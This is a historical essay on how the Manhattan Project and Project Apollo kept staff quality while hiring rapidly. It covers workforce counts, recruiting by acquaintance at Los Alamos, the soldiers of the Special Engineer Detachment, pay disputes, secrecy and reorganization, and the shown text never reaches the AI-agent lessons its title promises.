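# How the Manhattan Project and Apollo kept staff quality while growing fast, and what this suggests for AI research agents

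## What the two programs were and what talent quality means

The Manhattan Project was the American program, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Project Apollo was the American program that landed people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Each began with a small group of specialists and then went through a ramp-up, a planned and rapid increase in staff over a few years. During the ramp-up, each took on scientists and engineers faster than the country was training them. It is hard to establish how they kept staff quality high enough to succeed, because neither program seems to have measured that quality directly.

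The Army Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan District in August 1942 to run the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer with long experience of large construction jobs, directed the project from 1942 to 1946. Under Groves, J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from the University of California, led the Los Alamos Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs. Two enormous industrial sites supplied the material for them. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, also called the Clinton Engineer Works, enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. The project tested its first device on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan the following month.

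Apollo had more time to prepare than the Manhattan Project. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened in October 1958, taking over the staff and laboratories of an older aviation research agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon before the decade was out. By then the United States had put one man into space, on a fifteen-minute suborbital flight. James Webb ran NASA from 1961 to 1968. Robert Gilruth, an aeronautical engineer from NACA, headed the Houston center responsible for the spacecraft. Wernher von Braun, who had built rockets for Germany and then for the American Army, headed the Alabama center responsible for the launch vehicles. NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the transcript of a discussion among Apollo's managers, includes Gilruth's recollection of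 telling Kennedy that he wasn't sure a landing was possible. The first landing was on 20 July 1969, and the sixth and last was in December 1972.

### How many people worked on them

Published totals for the Manhattan Project's workforce run from 120,000 to more than 600,000, mostly because they count different things. The Manhattan District's own personnel history gives a peak of 120,000, a rounded count of people employed by its contractors, the companies and universities that built and ran the plants and did the research. A monthly table in the same volume gives 125,310 for June 1944, with 84,547 in construction and 40,763 in operation and research. General accounts often give nearly 130,000. The District's count excludes soldiers, and the about 6,000 enlisted men the Army eventually allowed it may explain much of the difference.

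All of these are headcounts at one moment. The number of people who passed through was several times larger because so many left. Construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workforce every month in the spring of 1944, and at Oak Ridge the monthly rate was 17 percent. The National Park Service puts the number who contributed at over 500,000. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains where a number of that size comes from. A chart in the District's records shows roughly 610,000 hires and 560,000 departures up to the end of 1946. To estimate how many of those hires came before the war ended, Wellerstein assumed that contractors replaced about 17 percent of their workers each month, a rate he chose because it came close to reproducing the known total. He then removed everyone hired after August 1945, which left about 485,000.

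The estimate is reasonable, but it counts hires, and Wellerstein allows that some people may be counted more than once. Some very likely were. From August 1943 the District ran exit interview offices to persuade departing workers to go back to their jobs or take another on the same site, and anyone who left and later signed on with a different contractor would presumably count as a new hire. So "half a million people" is probably somewhat high, by an amount nobody can now determine.

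The figure of 400,000 people usually given for Apollo includes everyone paid for any NASA work, including science satellites, aeronautical research and the tracking stations. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) lists the number of scientists and engineers working for NASA and its contractors each year, along with their share of all employees. Dividing the number by the share gives a total workforce of about 47,000 in mid-1960, 412,000 in mid-1965 and 395,000 in mid-1966. NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight accounted for 50,350 of the 81,200 scientists and engineers in mid-1964, or 62 percent, and its share rose to 68 percent by 1966. If the rest of the workforce divided in the same proportions, which is a guess, crewed flight employed about 270,000 people at the peak. Apollo alone employed fewer, because the same office was also running Gemini, the program of two-man flights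 in Earth orbit that prepared for the Moon landings.

The 400,000 is a headcount on a single date, so the comparable figure for the bomb project is 125,000, not half a million. NASA's peak workforce was therefore about three times as large. But the bomb project grew much faster, going from almost nothing to its peak in 22 months.

### Who most of these people were

In June 1944, two thirds of the Manhattan Project's workforce were in construction. The Manhattan District wrote that a list of its jobs would make "a fairly complete dictionary" of occupations, including dredge crews, glassblowers and Nobel Prize winners, but that most of its people were construction workers or plant operators. There were far fewer chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians, but they were just as hard to find as the much larger numbers of people with common skills.

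The District did not count researchers separately from operators, so the researchers' exact share is unknown, but it must have been small. Tennessee Eastman, which ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, employed 22,500 people at its peak, equal to about a third of the peak total for operation and research. Los Alamos barely shows up on the chart of contractors' employment, and Wellerstein reads it as a couple of thousand people at most.

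In its statistics, NASA defined scientists and engineers as staff whose work required a four-year degree in science, engineering or mathematics. They made up about 23 percent of the combined workforce in 1966. Most of the other 77 percent worked for contractors, where they machined, assembled and tested the hardware or served as clerks, guards and maintenance crews. Not all the scientists and engineers were researchers, and many supervised contracts or checked designs. More than four fifths of them worked in industry and under 3 percent at universities and nonprofits.

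Hiring 80,000 construction workers in a year and a half shows little about whether a laboratory can double its physicists without lowering its standards. The research staffs also grew quickly, and a shortage of able people would have hurt most there.

### Why fast hiring should lower quality

Talent quality here means how well the people hired can do the work needed. We should expect it to fall during a ramp-up because few people are very well suited to any difficult job. An employer who knows who they are will hire them first, so each later round has to draw on people the earlier rounds passed over.

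The fall is easy to miss because it shows up in the marginal recruit, the next person hired, well before it shows up in the average. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers who each complete ten analyses a year, and it hires an eleventh who completes five. The new recruit is half as productive as the others, but the average drops only to about 9.5, which few directors would notice. The laboratory's output still rises from 100 to 105 analyses a year, but if helping the newcomer means each of the other ten completes half an analysis less, the gain is zero.

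There is some evidence that managers of the period thought in these terms. In 1949 Congress gave NACA ten specially paid positions to attract outside scientists, but NACA's leaders decided to fill them from within. According to Levine, they reasoned that anyone they could recruit would probably be less qualified than their own branch chiefs, and that "to bring such men of lesser quality into the agency" at higher pay would provoke resignations.

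But the reason for that was money. Industry paid engineers more than the government could, so NACA could recruit only people willing to accept less. The general argument is weak here because it assumes that an employer meets candidates in order of ability and that the terms on offer stay the same. A program with enough money or political backing can change both, as the Manhattan District did. By June 1944 it had first priority for workers nationwide. When it needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers late that year, the government had already authorized their release over the protests of other war employers, and recruiting teams found them all within a month. The District also admitted paying scientists more than it thought justified, because the project could not succeed without them. Under those conditions a later recruit may be as good as an early one, but other programs lose the people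 it recruits.

### What the records can show

Direct measurements of staff quality are missing for both programs, so any judgment must rely on indirect signs, all of which can mislead.

Degrees are the easiest to count, but completing a course of study shows very little about how good someone was at it. NASA's category has the added problem of describing the job, so the statistics are the same whether a mediocre or an excellent engineer fills a job that requires an engineering degree. The share of scientists and engineers in the combined workforce stayed near a quarter or a little under throughout the 1960s, which is evidence that the mix of jobs held steady but not of how good the people in them were.

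Experience is a better guide when the new work resembles the old, but much of the work in both programs had no precedent. Howard Tindall, who planned the Gemini missions and became one of NASA's experts on orbital mechanics, recalled in the NASA discussion that he and others like him were mechanical engineers who knew nothing about the subject when the space program started. Ranking him by his experience in 1958 would have underrated him.

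Of the signs of talent quality, output is the hardest to trace back to the staff, though people look to it first because the bombs exploded and the astronauts came home. A program's results depend on money, equipment, time and luck as well as ability. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several ways of producing its bomb material at once, so that one team's failure need not stop the whole effort. Each program also happened only once, so there is no similar program with weaker staff to compare it with.

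Error rates come closer to measuring what matters, but they depend on how much inspection there is. A contractor that doubles its inspectors can record more mistakes even if its workers are making fewer. Dismissals have a similar flaw. The Manhattan District recorded that on Hanford construction between April and June 1944, three workers resigned for every one dismissed, and 24 percent of the dismissals were for unsatisfactory work (the rest were for absenteeism). A fifth of the workforce left each month, so a little over 1 percent a month were dismissed for doing the job badly. That could mean that nearly everyone was competent, or that foremen who badly needed workers tolerated poor work.

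Finally, accident counts depend more on the type of work than on who does it. Wellerstein notes that construction workers usually ran the greatest risks on the bomb project, not from radiation but from the ordinary dangers of large building sites, where people died under cement trucks. A rise in accidents might mean that new hires were less careful, or only that more construction was under way. Distinguishing the two requires comparing accidents per hour worked on the same task at different dates.

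No single sign is strong evidence of a real decline. Several signs changing together are much stronger evidence, for instance if errors on the same task rise just as less experienced people take it over.

### Three practices

Both programs relied on three practices that made it less necessary for every recruit to be outstanding. The simplest was to spend the most care, and often the most money, on a small number of leaders who then chose and directed the others. On the Manhattan Project, salaries above $9,000 a year needed approval from Groves and the Under Secretary of War, who granted it in some cases for top professionals and executives. At NASA, the Administrator could fill some senior posts, called excepted positions, outside normal civil service rules and pay. These were seldom more than 2 percent of the agency's staff, but Levine describes them as among the strongest means Administrators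 had of shaping the agency.

Good leaders cannot personally watch thousands of people, so both programs also came to supervise through a hierarchy. Each group has a head who assigns its work, checks it and answers to someone above, which gives a weak recruit's mistakes a fair chance of being noticed by someone able to recognize them. Owen Morris, who managed Apollo's lunar module, recalled in the NASA discussion that on smaller projects he had known almost everyone and had managed mostly through personal relations. In a program of "tens of thousands of people", he said, getting communication and organization to work was probably the biggest challenge. But supervisors have to be competent too, and a program needs more of them as it grows, so part of the recruiting problem becomes finding good supervisors.

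Routinization means breaking skilled work into fixed steps that a person with short training can do reliably. Unlike the other two practices, it changes the job rather than the recruit. Talent quality depends on how well people fit the work needed, so someone who would fail as a physicist can be an excellent operator of a machine that physicists designed. Routinization also greatly increases the number of possible candidates. The Manhattan District found its production trainees the same way it found maids and cafeteria workers, by sending paid recruiters on fixed rounds of the public employment offices.

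## 1939–1943: Recruiting the first atomic scientists

The bomb project recruited its first scientists through personal acquaintances. Nobody could find nuclear physicists at the public employment offices, but they worked at a limited number of universities, and the senior ones mostly knew each other.

### From scattered groups to one laboratory

Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that the uranium nucleus can split. Physicists at several American universities then began studying whether the splitting could spread through uranium in a chain reaction. Some of the most active were refugees. Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Nazi Germany, worked on the problem at Columbia. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian, was at Princeton. At Berkeley, Ernest Lawrence ran the Radiation Laboratory, known for its cyclotrons, which accelerate particles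 and fire them at a target.

The government organized this work slowly. According to Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, President Roosevelt's first uranium committee, formed in October 1939, had three members, two of whom were military officers. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer, took over the work as head of a new National Defense Research Committee. A year later he moved up to direct the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, replaced him as head of the committee. By the time the bomb project needed large numbers of physicists, most physicists doing war work were university employees under OSRD contracts, so Bush and Conant had more power than anyone else to move them.

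In January 1942 Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, brought the chain-reaction research together there in a new Metallurgical Laboratory. Fermi came from Columbia to lead the physicists, Wigner from Princeton to lead the theorists, and Glenn Seaborg from Berkeley to work on plutonium chemistry. They brought people with them. Herbert Anderson followed Fermi from Columbia, and Anderson and Seaborg each had a research assistant.

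The design of the bomb itself got much less attention until June 1942, when Oppenheimer took charge of it. He had a few theorists at Berkeley, and experimenters at nine universities and institutes worked on the problem under separate contracts. By October the leaders had decided they could not design a weapon this way and needed a single laboratory.

### How Oppenheimer chose people

Groves chose Oppenheimer as director against most of the usual signs of quality. Atomic Archive's *Oppenheimer and Groves* lists the doubts about him: he had little administrative experience, his politics were left-wing, and he had not won a Nobel Prize, though several of the scientists he would direct had.

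Oppenheimer relied heavily on acquaintance when choosing scientists. On 9 November 1942 he sent Groves a list of 44 men from 17 universities and research institutes (Oppenheimer 1942). He put an initial beside a name if he, Lawrence or Edwin McMillan, a Berkeley physicist who was helping to plan the laboratory, knew the man personally and expected him to work out well there. Thirty of the 44 names have at least one initial, including those of all seven theorists and 13 of the 15 men whom Oppenheimer wanted to pull out of other jobs. The seven theorists and Felix Bloch of Stanford, who is listed as an experimenter, were the eight people who had joined him at a conference on the bomb in Berkeley that summer.

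But only ten of the 22 experimenters already working for the project have an initial, and Oppenheimer told Groves that he did not know many of them well. They were on the list because someone else had chosen them. Nobody vouched for Joseph McKibben of Wisconsin or his two colleagues, for instance, but his group had two Van de Graaff accelerators that the laboratory needed. Oppenheimer did not list "the very large number" of students working with these men. So most of the leaders were chosen through personal acquaintance, and the leaders had already chosen everyone else.

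Moving whole groups saved a lot of time. Group leaders already knew what each member could do, and the members were used to working together. They also brought their equipment, which was nearly impossible to buy quickly in wartime. The Manhattan District's history of Los Alamos, by laboratory administrator David Hawkins, lists the two Wisconsin machines, another accelerator from Illinois, chemical and low-temperature apparatus from Berkeley, and a cyclotron on loan from Harvard. The physicists needed the accelerators to measure how uranium and plutonium respond to neutrons, and according to the history, experiments began much earlier because of them.

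A group from Princeton brought the Harvard cyclotron to New Mexico. Robert Wilson had led their project to separate uranium isotopes until Lawrence, who preferred his own method, closed it down. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Wilson recalled that the group had perhaps twenty people and that Oppenheimer wanted all of them. They agreed to go together. Before the move, they went to Harvard, learned to run the cyclotron and took it apart for shipping.

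Oppenheimer did not expect everyone to be outstanding. His secretary, Priscilla Duffield, recalled him discussing with the theorist Robert Serber "how one man's brilliance might mobilize another's rather more pedestrian abilities".

### Getting people released

Wilson's move caused trouble because nobody had told Henry Smyth, the Princeton professor in charge of the project. According to the historian Bob Seidel in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Smyth complained to Conant, who decided that from then on he would speak to the head of a department or laboratory before Oppenheimer approached anyone in it. Once the head agreed, Oppenheimer would try to persuade the candidate. If the candidate hesitated, Conant or Groves or both would write to say how much the war effort needed him.

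Oppenheimer's (1943) letter to Conant of 6 April shows how delicate recruiting could be. Marshall Holloway was leading a small team at Purdue University that would move to Los Alamos after finishing its experiments in the summer. Two of the team belonged to Purdue, and Oppenheimer expected their department head to be reluctant to lose them. He asked whether Conant would request their leave at once, four months early, so that Purdue could train other people to run its cyclotron. Oppenheimer also gave up on two other men, because a colleague had looked into the case and concluded that Los Alamos would not be justified in insisting.

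The main competitor was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which despite its name developed radar. It had already hired many of the country's nuclear physicists, including four of the 15 men Oppenheimer wanted to recruit from other jobs. Its deputy director, Isidor Rabi, turned down a post at Los Alamos because he thought the country could lose the war for lack of good radar, though he agreed to consult. His concern was reasonable, since in early 1943 radar was already helping the Allies and nobody knew whether a bomb was possible in time.

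Oppenheimer also had to recruit people without saying what the work was, where it was or how long it would last. This was another reason to start with people he knew, since they were more likely than strangers to leave an important job on his word.

High priority helped the laboratory get good people, but by Seidel's count Oppenheimer recruited only 15 of the 33 physicists he sought. Conant could not get the theorist John Van Vleck away from Harvard, the university Conant himself ran. Lawrence refused to release Franz Kurie, one of the three men Oppenheimer had wanted to help him plan the laboratory. In November, Oppenheimer had wanted 15 men who held other jobs. Five of them (Robert Bacher, Robert Christy, Richard Feynman, Donald Kerst and Wilson) were among the main early arrivals, and three more, including Fermi, came in 1944.

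### The dispute over military rank

Groves wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory whose scientists would serve as Army officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed. On 30 January 1943 he met Rabi and Bacher, a Cornell physicist then working on radar at MIT, at a New York hotel. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory. Bacher said later that it took some time to get the answer out of Oppenheimer, and that it horrified him and Rabi.

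They objected that if a military superior gave an order on a scientific question, the whole laboratory would have to obey it and would, as Oppenheimer reported their argument to Conant, "lose its scientific autonomy". They also expected friction and poor morale. Bacher and Hans Bethe, the Cornell theorist whom Oppenheimer wanted to lead the theoretical work, had both dealt with Army officers at MIT and thought military control too inflexible for research.

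Oppenheimer warned Conant that refusing these terms would cause the laboratory to lose the MIT physicists and many people who had already accepted. Recruiting through a network gave its members bargaining power. An unknown applicant who disliked wearing a uniform would not have been hired, but Bacher's views influenced other people the laboratory needed.

Groves and Conant (1943) set out the compromise in their letter of 25 February to the new director, *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*. The laboratory would be entirely civilian during its first stage, when the work was mainly research. Its scientists and engineers would become officers for the dangerous later stage of developing and assembling the bomb, which would not begin before 1 January 1944. Oppenheimer would control all the scientific work and be responsible for secrecy among the civilians. He could now tell candidates that the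 job was to develop and manufacture "an instrument of war".

Bacher accepted and at the same time handed in his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. "I knew you could not run it that way," he explained in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum. The Army never made the change. Bacher believed that Groves had reached the same conclusion, since as far as he knew Groves never mentioned the subject again. According to the Manhattan District's Los Alamos history, the laboratory stayed civilian because the problems people had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear. Many soldiers later worked there, but the Army did not turn the civilian scientists into officers.

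Many of the scientists also opposed compartmentalization, the practice of limiting each worker's knowledge to what that worker's own task requires. Oppenheimer was able to allow free discussion inside the laboratory in return for strict isolation from the outside. Even so, Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist who had come as Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned within a few months in protest at Groves's secrecy policy.

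### What the scientists were paid

According to the Manhattan District's personnel history, which covers the other sites but not Los Alamos, university scientists probably received the largest raises of anyone on the project. University salaries were traditionally low, but they covered only nine or ten months' work, and professors could add lecture fees and book royalties. On the project they lost most of these advantages, worked long hours and met industrial scientists who earned much more. The District tried to keep the increases as small as possible, but it needed these scientists and met even the salary demands it thought too high.

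Los Alamos began with two pay systems. One was an OSRD scale based on a scientist's degrees and the years since receiving them. The other, which the staff called "no loss no gain", kept people at their old rate. A professor who had earned $4,000 for ten months at a university would get $4,800 for twelve months at Los Alamos. Under this system, people from industry earned more than professors doing similar work. Technicians without degrees, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them.

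The laboratory proposed a system of raises in June 1943, but the District did not approve it until February 1944, and until then there was no way to promote anyone. The plan also did not allow for raising salaries above $400 a month. Many people's pay was out of line with their responsibility and usefulness, and the younger scientists had the most to complain about.

There is little sign that pay determined who went to Los Alamos, or that the best people there were paid more. Hawkins thought the scientists put up with the isolation because the work interested them and they knew it was important. The laboratory found it harder to hire technicians and office staff, who had less reason to feel that way.

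### How many people the laboratory needed

Oppenheimer, McMillan and John Manley, an Illinois physicist, first planned for about 100 scientists, with administrators, technicians and workshop staff making the total somewhat larger. Groves's people had chosen a remote mesa partly because it was hard to reach, and they did not think the difficult access would matter much for such a small staff.

Oppenheimer arrived in Santa Fe on 15 March 1943, before the buildings were finished, and the laboratory's offices moved up to the mesa in mid-April. Serber gave the new arrivals lectures on what physicists already knew about the bomb, and two weeks of conferences followed to plan the research. Housing was so short in May that the laboratory's governing board was assigning the last six apartments itself. The original housing was full by the beginning of summer, and from June to October the laboratory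 had to house staff in a lodge 14 miles away.

The staff at Los Alamos doubled about every nine months on average, a rate that would have produced eightfold growth between April 1943 and July 1945. According to the Manhattan District's Los Alamos history, a small community of scientists became a large industrial laboratory, and much of this growth could not be foreseen because it arose from the research. That explanation is only partly convincing. The planners could not have known which design problems would prove hardest, but they did know that the laboratory would eventually have to develop, test and assemble a weapon, since the compromise over military rank depended on it. Their estimate seems to have covered the research but left out most of the engineering.

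Recruiting by acquaintance also worked less well as the laboratory grew. It needed few additional senior scientists, and its members usually knew them already. But it needed many junior scientists and skilled technicians, and secrecy kept it from sending recruiters to universities to find them. From late 1943 the Army supplied many of them as soldiers.

### Whether this was selection by merit

The laboratory's historians say its leaders simply wanted the best people, according to *Looks can be deceiving* (Gibson, 2022), an article in the laboratory's magazine. Gibson counts 17 Nobel laureates among the wartime staff and consultants, more than half of them born abroad.

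There is good evidence that acquaintances judged ability well. Fermi already had a Nobel Prize when Oppenheimer sent his list to Groves, and ten more of the 44 men on it later won one. Feynman, one of the ten, was a young member of Wilson's group at Princeton. He has no initial beside his name, so in his case, for example, a group brought in someone remarkable whom the planners did not know.

Oppenheimer's judgments within the list are harder to assess. He divided the 29 men already working for him into 13 who were essential and 16 who would be "good to have". Eleven of the 13 had someone who personally vouched for them, compared with six of the 16. He may have known the best people because they were the best, or he may have thought more highly of people he knew. Nine of the 13 led a group or division at Los Alamos at some point during the war, compared with three of the 16, but this doesn't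 settle the matter because Oppenheimer made the appointments.

The network was narrow. Six universities (Berkeley, Cornell, Wisconsin, Stanford, Princeton and Illinois) supplied 27 of the 44. This was partly because nuclear physics needed expensive machines, and able people tended to go where the machines were. But an equally able physicist elsewhere with no friend on the project had almost no way in, because the project took no applications and kept its jobs secret. It is not known how many people this excluded.

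Oppenheimer's list included only men, and few women worked at Los Alamos as scientists, although many had technical jobs there. Gibson reports that no African Americans worked at the wartime laboratory, though they did work at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Chicago. Alan Carr, the laboratory's senior historian, attributes this mostly to the population of the surrounding area. That might explain the construction crews, but not the scientists, whom Oppenheimer recruited from all over the country.

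The same network was unusually open to Jewish refugees. In this respect the project chose better than the American universities and companies that limited how many Jews they would hire. Some of the refugees had run into those limits, but by 1942 a number of the most distinguished had posts at good universities and were well known to other physicists. Bethe, who had left Germany, was at Cornell and had written the standard review of nuclear physics. Emilio Segrè, who had left Italy, was at Berkeley, and Oppenheimer marked him as essential although he was not yet a citizen. A roster from May 1945 suggests that about two thirds of the Theoretical Division's leaders were Jewish.

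Recruiting through acquaintances worked less well outside the recruiters' own field. Los Alamos hired mainly nuclear physicists because its recruiters were nuclear physicists and hired people they knew. One of the laboratory's hardest problems was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to detonate. Metal flows like a liquid under such pressures, and the staff had little experience with the physics of flow. The Manhattan District's Los Alamos history describes the staff's early work on the subject as too formal and mathematical, and credits most of the physical understanding to two consultants, the mathematician John von Neumann and the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor.

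## 1943–1945: Enlarging Los Alamos with soldiers and a management hierarchy

The staff of the Los Alamos Laboratory was entirely civilian in May 1943, but two years later nearly half of its 2,231 members were soldiers. In the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory, Hawkins counted 1,109 civilians and 1,055 men of the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), the Army unit that assigned technically trained soldiers to the bomb project. The other 67 were presumably members of the Women's Army Corps, whom he charted separately.

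If the staff doubled every nine months, it numbered about 325 in April 1943 and 1,100 in August 1944. The April figure is probably too high, because the laboratory seems to have grown fastest at the start. Its monthly salary bill rose from about $50,000 in June 1943 to $160,000 in June 1944. The laboratory had no system for giving raises for most of that year, so the civilian staff probably about tripled. By June 1945 the salary bill was $175,000, plus about $130,000 for shop workers who had been moved to hourly pay. Total civilian pay had nearly doubled in a year, partly because pay rates had risen. These figures exclude the soldiers, whom the Army paid separately.

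The number of soldiers in the summer of 1945 is less certain. The detachment had about 1,800 men at Los Alamos in August. Edith Truslow, an Army officer there who wrote the Manhattan District's volume on the nonscientific side of the project, gives 1,823 for October. If all the men there in August worked for the laboratory, it gained roughly 750 soldiers in the three months after May, much faster than its usual growth. Some of the increase may be real, but Hawkins may also have left out men whom the Army counted in the detachment.

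### How soldiers came to fill half the jobs

Most of the men at Los Alamos were young enough for the draft. In May 1945 the scientists' average age was 29, and the most common age was 27. The laboratory wanted to keep them for their skills and because anyone who left took secrets with him. But local draft boards decided who could stay in a civilian job, and the laboratory couldn't tell them what its employees did. Hawkins, who handled many of these cases, relied more and more on the District to certify that a man was essential.

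In February 1944 the War Department forbade deferments for men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. The laboratory considered a small group of its men in that age range highly trained and essential. The Army drafted them and assigned them back to Los Alamos through the SED, so a young physicist could return to the laboratory on an enlisted man's pay.

The Army had created the detachment in May 1943 for cases like these, with about 300 places for the whole bomb project. That November, the detachment became a way to recruit new people. The laboratory was very short of junior scientists and still could not recruit them openly. The District offered it soldiers who were about to graduate from the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent soldiers to universities to study technical subjects. The laboratory still preferred civilians, but Hawkins thought it had no choice. The Army was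 drafting the young men the laboratory needed anyway, and often gave them work that made less use of their training.

The District looked for suitable men in several places. The headquarters of the training program arranged interviews with students and security clearances. A national roster of scientists, with nearly 600,000 names by July 1943, supplied the education, work history and draft status of people with the right skills. Colleges sent the names of students about to graduate. Samuel Arnold, a dean at Brown University, began helping in November 1943 and stayed on as the District's personnel liaison until the war ended. Merriam Trytten, who worked for the roster, spent several months visiting universities part-time and hiring young scientists for the laboratory. From June 1944 the detachment also supplied machinists and toolmakers who were already in the Army.

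This search reached well beyond Oppenheimer's acquaintances and relied on written qualifications instead of personal recommendations. By May 1945, 29 percent of the SED men at Los Alamos had college degrees, mostly in engineering, chemistry, physics and mathematics, and several had master's degrees or doctorates. Accounts of the detachment put its average score on the Army's general classification test at 133, the highest of any unit, on a scale where 100 was average. If this is right, it is the most direct measure available of staff quality on the bomb project, although the test measured general aptitude, not laboratory skill.

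The laboratory gave soldiers and civilians jobs and promotions under nearly the same policy, but it couldn't offer them the same living conditions. The Army had no housing for married enlisted men, and security rules kept their wives from living in Santa Fe. Many research groups worked long and irregular hours, which clashed with soldiers' barracks duties. Promotion in rank was soldiers' only material reward for good work, but for several months the detachment's commander and the laboratory had no consistent policy on it. Conditions improved from the summer of 1944, when the Army let the men visit their families on leave and a new commander accepted promotion recommendations from the laboratory's groups and divisions.

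These men also could not resign. This was a large advantage to the laboratory, which lost many of the civilian machinists it hired late in 1944, but it makes the soldiers' low turnover poor evidence that they were content.

### The first organization and the 1943 review

Oppenheimer was slow to decide who would be in charge of what. Manley later recalled pestering him for months for an organization chart, until in January 1943 Oppenheimer practically threw a piece of paper at him. The title of Seidel's article on the laboratory's early management, *Here's your damned organization chart*, comes from this story.

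By the summer of 1943 the laboratory had four divisions. Bethe led theoretical physics, Bacher led experimental physics, and Joseph Kennedy, a Berkeley chemist, led chemistry and metallurgy with Cyril Smith, a metallurgist from industry. William Parsons, a Navy captain, ran ordnance, which covered the mechanism of the bomb. Within each division, group leaders answered to the division leader, who answered to Oppenheimer. The division leaders and senior administrators sat with him on a governing board. Seidel writes that Oppenheimer meant the board only to advise him, but it gradually came to make policy.

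Group leaders mattered most for staff quality. The personnel office depended almost entirely on what group and division leaders told it about hiring and pay. In May 1945 most civilians were scientists and most soldiers were technicians, so a typical young soldier probably worked under a civilian scientist.

This arrangement took up much of the scientists' time. Hawkins explained that large-scale organized research was so new that no profession of scientific administrators existed to hire from. The laboratory could either bring in many administrators who knew nothing of research or let the scientists do most of the work themselves. It mostly relied on the scientists, which he thought increased unity but reduced efficiency. For the first eight months the governing board spent perhaps two thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport and salaries, and even a request for one pickup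 truck went up to the board.

Groves sent a committee to review the laboratory in its first weeks. Warren Lewis of MIT led it, and its members included Van Vleck and an expert on gun design. Its report of 10 May 1943 approved the nuclear physics program but called for two large additions to the laboratory's work.

One was purifying plutonium, which might otherwise have gone to the chemists in Chicago. The committee argued that Los Alamos would be responsible for making the weapon work and would have to repurify the material after experiments anyway. It estimated that this would take another 30 chemists and technicians. The other was ordnance. The original plan had been to nearly finish the nuclear physics before starting large-scale work on the mechanism, but Oppenheimer had argued in March that the mechanism was urgent. The committee agreed and estimated that starting on it would require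 doubling the laboratory's staff.

Within two months of Oppenheimer's arrival in New Mexico, Groves had received an official report that the laboratory would have to be at least twice as large as planned. This is another reason to doubt that the growth was unforeseeable.

The committee also wanted a director of ordnance and engineering, an associate director who could stand in for Oppenheimer, and an administrator to handle nontechnical matters and relations with the Army. Parsons arrived in June for the ordnance post, but David Dow, a New York lawyer, did not take over nontechnical administration until January 1944, and the laboratory had no associate director until August.

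The report was favorable about the scientists' competence and how Oppenheimer had assigned them. It is the only outside assessment of the staff in the official history, but it is of limited use because the committee visited before the SED existed and before almost all of the growth.

### Secrecy and the weekly colloquium

Condon resigned on 26 April 1943 over Groves's compartmentalization policy, which he thought left Oppenheimer with "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". According to Seidel, Condon believed the security rules would keep the laboratory from dealing effectively with the rest of the project. Oppenheimer never managed to replace Condon.

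Condon had a good case. The review committee noted that the laboratory had learned "somewhat by accident" of uranium hydride, which looked for a time like a possible bomb material. Under rules from June 1943, named representatives of Los Alamos and Chicago could exchange information on chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear measurements, but not on the design of weapons or production reactors. The production estimates that reached Los Alamos that summer were vague and contradictory, and the governing board said it was impossible to make a sensible schedule from them. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit Oak Ridge until November.

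Scientists could discuss their work freely inside the laboratory, including at a weekly technical colloquium. Bethe proposed the colloquium, and the board put Edward Teller, one of the theorists, in charge. A scientist who attended regularly would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Groves objected that this was a major security risk. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would be more careful to keep it secret. Groves agreed to the colloquium for the sake of morale and unity, but barred discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules.

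It is hard to say whether the colloquium improved anyone's research. Hawkins conceded that it was the hardest of the laboratory's communication channels to justify on narrow technical grounds, but he valued it for keeping up a sense of common effort. Speakers also left out some numbers and tactical details. A better argument for it may be that few of the problems at Los Alamos could be solved within one discipline, so people had to know enough about each other's work to notice when a result affected their own.

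The colloquium was also open only to staff members, whom the laboratory defined as people with scientific degrees or equivalent training. Seven in ten SED men had no degree, so a large share of the later arrivals were probably not eligible.

### The reorganization of August 1944

Until the summer of 1944 the laboratory was organized mainly around building a gun-type bomb, with implosion as a fallback. The gun design fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to make a mass large enough to explode.

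Segrè's group then measured the neutrons emitted by plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge. Reactor plutonium contains a heavier isotope, plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split on their own and release neutrons. In a gun these neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. The uranium gun could go ahead, but the plutonium from Hanford would be useless for a bomb unless implosion worked.

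Oppenheimer rearranged most of the laboratory that August. Bacher took charge of a new Weapon Physics Division, which studied how an implosion behaved. It combined several of his own groups with several from ordnance. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert, led a new Explosives Division, which also took groups from ordnance. Wilson got the remaining experimental physicists, and Parsons kept the rest of ordnance. The theoretical and chemistry divisions kept their formal structure, but much of their work changed. Bethe's theoretical division assigned its groups to advise particular experimental groups and attend their meetings.

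Parsons and Fermi, who arrived in September, became associate directors. Parsons was responsible for ordnance, engineering and delivery, and Fermi for research and theory.

Oppenheimer had recently replaced the overburdened governing board with one board for administration and another for technical questions. The technical board soon stopped meeting because specialized committees had taken over its work. One of these, the Cowpuncher Committee, was responsible for "riding herd" on the implosion program.

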